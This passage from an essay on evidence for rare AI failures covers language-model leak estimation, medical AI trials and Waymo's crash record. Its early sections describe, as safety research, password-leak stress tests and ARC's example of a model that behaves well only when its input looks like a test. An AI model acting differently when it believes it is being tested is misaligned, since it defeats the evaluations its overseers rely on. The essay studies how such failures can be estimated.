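Failures can become more predictable without becoming rarer. In an early version of the experiment, which did not prevent training from raising the risk, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main experiments avoided this by blocking changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

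The leak probabilities also covered only the first word of each reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version in none. By the rule of three, this result supports a leak rate below about 1 in 2,700 for that set of prompts. This is good evidence of improvement, but the bound is far weaker than a figure with 40 zeros.

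This training needs large sets of examples that include the rare failures. It can help a developer who knows about a type of attack and wants reliable forecasts for new passwords or new tasks. It doesn't protect against types of failure that are missing from the training sets.

Comparing test and deployment questions cannot fully solve the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of questions can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. The gap between worst cases can come from questions so rare that they barely affect the measures. A user who can detect a large shift in common questions may therefore have no way to detect the small shift that produces the worst failure.

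### Estimating from a model's internals

Some failures may be too hard for any search to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who knows how the function works can treat its outputs as random and calculate the probability of that output directly.

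The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, wants to do something similar for neural networks. Its 2024 paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is mainly about a model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. Testers might never find an input that makes such a model misbehave, but the model's internal calculations might still show that misbehaviour is possible and roughly how likely it is.

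The post gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. No test could reveal an event that rare, but the 1% figures are easy to measure. The estimate is weak because it assumes independence. If the 20 features were always active together, the probability would be 1 in 100. A user can check whether pairs of features tend to be active together in ordinary data, but not whether all 20 are in unusual situations missing from the data.

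Wu and Hilton tested this approach on language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often random text would make a model choose a particular next word, for words with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true values using about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text, and limited each estimation method to the equivalent of 65,536 runs. One method split the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombined every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method gave better estimates than direct sampling but worse ones than importance sampling.

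That ranking depends on how estimates of zero are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest words because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which they knew but a developer with a real system would not. Parulekar and Liu also find that the recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent.

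Parulekar and Liu propose a score that can handle zeros and a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. If each of nine stages keeps the 10% of internal states closest to the event, the final probability is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion. At each stage, the method generates new internal states from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, so it assumes that this distribution is still accurate far from the data. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because its errors were usually overestimates. A safety team might reasonably prefer overestimates, but this tendency in small models does not guarantee that the next estimate will be high.

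ARC's most recent method uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply it to simple networks with random weights. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, using a bell curve with corrections. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes matched the accuracy of direct sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

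The advantage was greater for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that a calculation using as much compute as N direct samples sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. For example, with the compute needed for 10,000 runs, it could estimate the probability of an event that happens once in a million runs. Taking 10,000 direct samples would miss that event 99% of the time.

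The method depends on these networks being untrained. In a random network, the distribution inside each layer stays close to a bell curve, so a few corrections are enough. Training can create patterns that those corrections leave out, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on one of them. A user could detect a poor approximation by comparing it with direct samples for common events, but not for events too rare to sample.

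*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a 2026 call from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for better estimation methods, offers at least $100,000 in prizes. It says that current methods break down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses a trained model with just 432 parameters. For a model of that size, ARC would consider an estimate from the internals that matched random sampling "a major research breakthrough".

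## Randomised trials of medical AI

Every method for estimating rare failures depends on an assumption about how the system fails, but a randomised trial does not. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new system or to current practice and compare the results. On average, random assignment balances the two groups on everything else that affects the outcome, including factors nobody recorded. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from the new system or from chance, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could explain. If the system harms patients in a way nobody foresaw, the harm worsens its group's results even if nobody understands the cause.

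### Showing that a system is not much worse

Some medical AI is meant mainly to save labour, so the main question is whether it makes care worse. No trial can prove that two systems perform exactly equally, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin before they see any results. This margin is the largest loss of performance they will accept as "no worse". If the whole confidence interval for the difference in performance lies on the acceptable side of the margin, the new system is non-inferior.

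The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists look for cancers. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that were visible on the mammogram but that nobody reported.

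*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and assigned them to the two groups in equal proportions. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening was non-inferior because the upper limit of the interval was below 1.20, the ratio that corresponds to the trial's 20% margin.

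| Claim about interval cancers | Ratio required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI support increases them by less than 20% | below 1.20 | supported |
| AI support increases them by less than 10% | below 1.10 | open |
| AI support reduces them | below 1.00 | open |
| AI support cuts them by at least half | 0.50 or less | ruled out |

The first row is a certificate because, if AI support really increased interval cancers by 20%, a trial like this would show non-inferiority only about 2.5% of the time. The observed 12% reduction is an uncertified improvement. If the two methods were equally good, about 41% of trials would still show a difference at least this large.

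The interval is wide because its width depends on the number of cancers, not the number of women. With a and b cancers in the two groups, the limits are approximately

ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

For 82 and 93 cancers, this formula gives limits within about 0.01 of the published ones. It also implies that two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. To show it, the AI group needed an observed rate about 10% below the control group's. If the true rates were equal, a trial of this size would show non-inferiority only about a quarter of the time. Superiority is even harder to show. If AI support reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

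The verdict also depends on the margin, which is a judgement about acceptable harm. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A margin of 15% would have reversed the verdict on the same data. A screening programme that accepts this risk gets two benefits in return. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, reports that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and raised detection at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women.

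Those extra detections also explain most of the rise in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Screening with AI found about seven extra cancers for each interval cancer it appeared to prevent. Some of the others may have been dangerous cancers caught years early, and some may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Detection rates and two years of interval cancer data cannot show how many deaths AI support prevents.

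The evidence on the worst misses is encouraging but more limited. The AI group had 38 interval cancers classed as T2 or above (mostly tumours larger than 2 centimetres), compared with 48 in the control group. The formula gives an interval of about 0.52 to 1.21 for the ratio, and the upper end just exceeds the 20% margin. The trial therefore certifies a limit on the total number of interval cancers but not on the number of large ones.

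### Learning treatments from hospital records

MASAI's main result came out almost five years after the trial enrolled its first patient. Hospital records contain the outcomes of many thousands of treatment decisions, so researchers have tried to use them to evaluate new treatment policies without a trial.

The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about the best doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a system on intensive-care records to recommend doses. They reported that the estimated value of its choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors' choices. They also found mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's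 advice.

No patient had been treated on the system's advice, so the first claim rested on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from records of another. The usual tool is again importance sampling. Here each patient's weight is the product, over all of that patient's treatment decisions, of

(chance that the AI chooses this treatment) / (chance that doctors choose it)

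If the AI always recommends exactly one treatment, a single disagreement between doctor and AI gives the patient zero weight in the estimate. If doctors agree with the AI on 60% of decisions, independently each time, and a patient's stay involves 13 decisions, only about 1 patient in 770 contributes to the estimate.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured this problem with a similar sepsis policy. (Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the co-authors.) Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, with stays about a quarter as long as the average. The average death rate in these records is about 21%, and even a random sample of 25 patients would estimate it with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which is too imprecise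 to detect any plausible improvement in treatment.

One of the estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the doctors and the learned policy. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, usually because they were less ill. Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that an AI's policy is good because mortality is lowest where doctors' doses match it. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so low mortality near a policy's recommended dose is weak evidence that the policy is good.

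Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to similar criticism from another group in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They argued that their system could not simply be favouring untreated, healthier patients, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. The first point rules out the crudest version of the objection. The second is less reassuring, because with 5% agreement at each decision, only 1 patient in 8,000 would have received the recommended treatment three times in a row. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing.

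Having few usable records is a common problem, but it can be avoided. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* reports an effective sample of 3 patients out of 2,531 for a sedation policy. By contrast, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* kept more than half of its data informative by giving advice only where doctors already used several treatments for similar patients. A policy that stays close to current practice is easier to evaluate but has less room to improve on it.

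A larger effective sample does not remove confounding, which occurs when something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, learned a policy for preventing blood clots from the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Too few patients matched the policy for importance sampling, so Rhee used a fitted model of outcomes. The policy appeared to beat doctors (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders. But the policy's score depended on patients' disability after three months, which largely reflects how ill they were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the disability predicted by each patient's initial condition, the gain fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). The subtraction can remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates at most about 27%, which is too little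 to explain the fall.

### What prospective studies have found

The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in stages. In the first, described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the system would run in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts, with its advice hidden from the doctors on duty. In a second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, with a planned 64 participants, doctors would evaluate its advice in real time. The second study's registry entry has not changed since February 2023. No published trial appears to show whether giving doctors the AI Clinician's advice improves patient survival.

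The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave, and trials have tested part of this. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, found two adequately powered randomised trials of starting vasopressors early, and neither showed better survival. Observational studies had conflicted, which the review attributes mainly to differences in how ill the patients were and in what counted as "early". The trials gave every patient the same strategy, so they do not refute a policy that adapts to each patient, but they do show that a general shift in the AI Clinician's direction is not enough to save lives.

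A newer policy, for the drug vasopressin, has a stronger observational case. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 American hospitals not used in training. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy. But the policy would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. Doctors may have had good reasons for holding back that are missing from the records, which omitted the source of the infection, for example. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial that compares hospital guidelines for starting vasopressin earlier or later. The trial will test whether earlier use reduces deaths within 28 days, but not whether the learned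 policy chooses the right patients.

Trials of AI in intensive care more often show better processes of care than better survival. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials, five of AI and five of other decision-support software, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some measure of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse, but only two reduced deaths. In a 2026 trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena, AI feedback raised doctors' compliance with a sepsis protocol from 70.1% to 82.9%. It had no significant effect on mortality, but the trial covered only 301 patients and could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction.

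### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had tested it. An independent validation in 2021 found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review.

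Later studies confirmed the weak performance. They measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, which is 0.5 for random guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a value of 0.65 across 922,754 patients, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. One possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

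Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and beat the old one at each. This is good evidence that the new version predicts better, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

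A model that predicts better may not improve care. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the study excluded 30% of sepsis cases because they began before the model could give a reliable score, so the alarm would have come in time for only about 42% of all cases there. An alarm can also make the model look more accurate than it is by prompting the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely. They did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths, which a trial could do by randomly switching the alarms on for some wards and off for others.

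### What a trial leaves untested

Even a very large trial is too small to detect very rare harms. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared among the roughly 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group could still affect 1 woman in 18,000, or more than 50 in a programme that screens a million. A trial can also miss a common harm if nobody measures the outcome it affects.

Software often changes before a trial is over. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. The newer software looks at least as good, but the comparison does not show how radiologists would respond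 to its scores. Munoz and colleagues found that trials often fail to report which version they tested. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a result applies to the current version.

Repeating the trial for each new version would not fully solve the problem if each version only had to be non-inferior to the last. Four updates that each increased interval cancers by just under 20% could all pass and together roughly double the rate. Comparing every version with the original standard of care avoids this drift.

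Results may also differ in other hospitals. MASAI compared AI support with two radiologists per mammogram, whereas many American clinics use one, so the trial does not show how AI would compare with their current practice. In the Epic study, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another in the same country had to set it at 37. A hospital can run the software silently on its own patients to choose the right setting, but this will not show whether its staff will act on the alarms.

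## The crash record of driverless cars

The evidence on the safety of driverless cars in service comes from comparing their crashes with those of human drivers, because nobody has run a randomised trial. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities and publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

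In September 2026, Waymo extended its comparison to the end of June. It now covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
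| Any injury, vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Any injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Any injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided for the first three rows, and the counts are calculated from these. The previous version of Waymo's data covered 220.6 million miles to March 2026. It showed 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers, a 94% reduction. Those figures also imply three serious crashes, so the next 50 million miles added none.

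Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, mostly because other drivers run into its cars from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, covers crashes up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often. An automated car can be partly to blame when it is hit from behind. Among 53 front-to-rear crashes involving several companies' cars, the automated car struck the vehicle ahead in three but was probably or possibly the main cause of seven.

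### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that every operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. Its figures for human drivers come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Busy streets have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. If human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre, the benchmark for a fleet that does 75% of its driving in the centre is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5 injury crashes per million miles.

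The comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash involving two vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022. Counting crashes would therefore almost halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

Waymo's 95% confidence intervals use an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. For three serious crashes, the interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the expected number were 0.6, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Human drivers would have had about 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%. For percentages, Waymo uses an exact binomial method that also allows for chance in the human count, but that count is so large that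 the result hardly changes. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the difference in serious crashes, although the human benchmark could still be wrong.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the areas studied by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have roughly six such involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

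Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate, the expected number was only 1.1, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a clean record a third of the time. For the full 271.3 million miles, the three serious crashes could include anything from zero to three fatal ones:

| Fatal crashes | 95% interval for the expected number | Compared with 6.0 for human drivers |
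|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | at least 38% fewer |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | between 7% and over 99% fewer |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | between 96% fewer and 21% more |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | between 90% fewer and 47% more |

The record would show an improvement with zero or one fatal crash, but not with two or three. (The true number could also be higher, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.)

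The benchmark matters just as much. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads are usually less deadly. If the human fatal crash rate on Waymo's streets were half the rate across the whole area, human drivers would have had 3.0 fatal crashes, and even a record with no deaths would be inconclusive at this confidence level. This halved rate is almost the same as the rate used in the 275-million-mile calculation for a fleet without a death.

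The strong evidence on injuries does not settle whether driverless cars reduce deaths, because fatal crashes are a tiny share of injury crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be the same whether none or all three of its serious crashes were fatal. If all three were fatal, the reduction in fatal crashes would be only 50%, with an uncertainty interval that includes no reduction.

Waymo gives two other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Speeding and drunk or distracted drivers are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and its cars do not speed and have no human driver. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about familiar kinds of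 fatal crash, but a reconstruction of human crashes cannot include faults that only a driverless car has.

More miles will eventually show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. If Waymo's true rate is 80% below the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, it would need about 330 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. If its rate is only 50% lower, it would need about 1.1 billion miles for the same chance, which it would reach in four more years at its spring 2026 pace.

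A count of three can also change quickly. In November 2026, an oncoming car travelling at speed hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries. The same database lists crashes in Los Angeles in September and Atlanta in October in which fast-moving cars hit Waymos that were slowing or had stopped, allegedly causing serious injuries. If police classify all these injuries as serious, and no other serious crashes have occurred since June, the total would rise from three to seven vehicles over about 350 million miles, a rate still about 90% below the human benchmark.

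### Is the comparison fair?

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. Its method appeared in peer-reviewed papers, including one by Kusano and colleagues (2025) that covered 56.7 million miles. That study found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Peer reviewers can check a method but can't easily verify a company's mileage. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes, and that anyone can download its data and reproduce the results.

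The IIHS study is the closest thing to an independent check. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% of the 736 usable cases met that standard. Waymo cars without a human driver had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The study still depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Judging crashes by hand is also too slow for a growing fleet. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

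Insurance claims provide another check because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures insurers, first compared claims over 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims against Waymo. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent car models, the reductions were 90% and 86%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo staff helped write these studies too.

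Under-reporting explains some of the difference in minor injuries. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The choice of human benchmark has a larger effect, especially in San Francisco. Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is for the dense streets where its taxis drive and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. The lower figure covers a wider region, including Oakland, and counts only crashes reported to the police. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be a 47% reduction rather than 90%, which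 probably understates the improvement. For serious injuries across all five cities, the confidence interval would include zero improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

Another objection is that many of Waymo's cars are empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Only 19% of those caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 45% when someone was on board. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%.

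The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say beating it does not make a driverless car "safe". Waymo compares its software with a sober driver who always watches the road, but only in simulation, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

### Driving past stopped school buses

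When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already moved cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

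NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after the media published a video from Atlanta. Waymo updated the software in all affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, according to an NHTSA official's email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In one case, the car passed while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025).

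Crash averages could not have revealed this problem, because none of the violations caused a crash. They also cannot show how dangerous it was. By the rule of three, 19 passes without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 15% per pass. The real risk was probably much lower, since the cars could still detect and avoid children, but that argument relies on the software's design, not the crash record.

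Waymo began its recall announcement by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The pedestrian figure may well be correct, but it does not show whether the cars drive safely around school buses.

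The violations continued after the update. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin had counted 24 by January 2026. A district spokesperson, JJ Maldonado, again asked Waymo to stop driving when children were using the buses, according to Education Week (2026).

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so Waymo may be no worse than the average human driver even at this task.

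In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

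Neither statement shows how well the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, whereas nearly a year has passed since the update, and the fleet now drives more miles. Most incidents could therefore fall after the update even if the rate per mile dropped sharply. Citations also miss any violation that nobody recorded, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally, before and after the update.

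### New software, cities and roads

The school-bus fault arrived with a routine software release, but Waymo's crash rates combine many releases. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the record by release would leave too few miles for useful comparisons, so the record is a poor test of any single release. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, which means vehicles running the faulty release drove roughly 18 million miles while it was in wide use. At Waymo's usual rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is 0.2. If the release had been ten times as dangerous, there would still have been a 14% chance of no serious crashes. Evidence from older releases can support a new one only if there is also an argument that the change did no harm.

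The evidence transfers somewhat better between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says in a statement published by Waymo (2026) that this consistency strengthens the conclusions. Results for individual cities can still be weak. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would also have none 15% of the time.

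New conditions are a bigger problem than new street layouts. The five cities have almost no snow, but Waymo is preparing to operate without human drivers in Denver. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In 2026, NHTSA acknowledged two recalls, one in May because cars could drive into standing water on higher-speed roads and one in June because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. An average from city streets provides little evidence about either hazard.

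### Which claims the record supports

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on surface streets in these five cities. The difference is much larger than chance could explain, and it remains under reasonable changes to the benchmark. The claim about deaths is plausible but unproven. The record is only indirect evidence about how safe the cars are with a new release, in a snowy city or on a freeway.

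Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and assesses it before release. It says that its crash statistics are not meant for this purpose. Crash data can later show that a safety case was wrong, but in the school-bus incidents the warning came from video, citations and Waymo's own monitoring, before anyone was hurt.

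## Three decisions made without proof of safety

Few developers have a record like Waymo's when someone has to decide whether to allow their system. Three recent decisions show how people reason with less evidence. California let Cruise run driverless taxis, the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system, and Anthropic judged that its most capable models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

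Such cases can show how an argument from uncertified evidence goes wrong, but not how often, because bad outcomes are more likely to be reported. Suppose companies make 100 releases on uncertified evidence and 5 turn out badly. If reporters cover all 5 failures but only 1 in 20 of the successes, about half the cases readers hear about will be failures.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise was the driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors. In September 2023, it compared its first million driverless miles with human driving and reported 65% fewer collisions overall, 94% fewer in which its car was the main cause, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The human figure, about one collision per 15,000 miles, came from a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, done with the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech.

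This was a fairly good comparison, because the human drivers did similar work in the same city and the study counted minor collisions that police records miss. The percentages imply about 23 collisions for Cruise, compared with 65 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%, so chance alone could not explain the whole difference.

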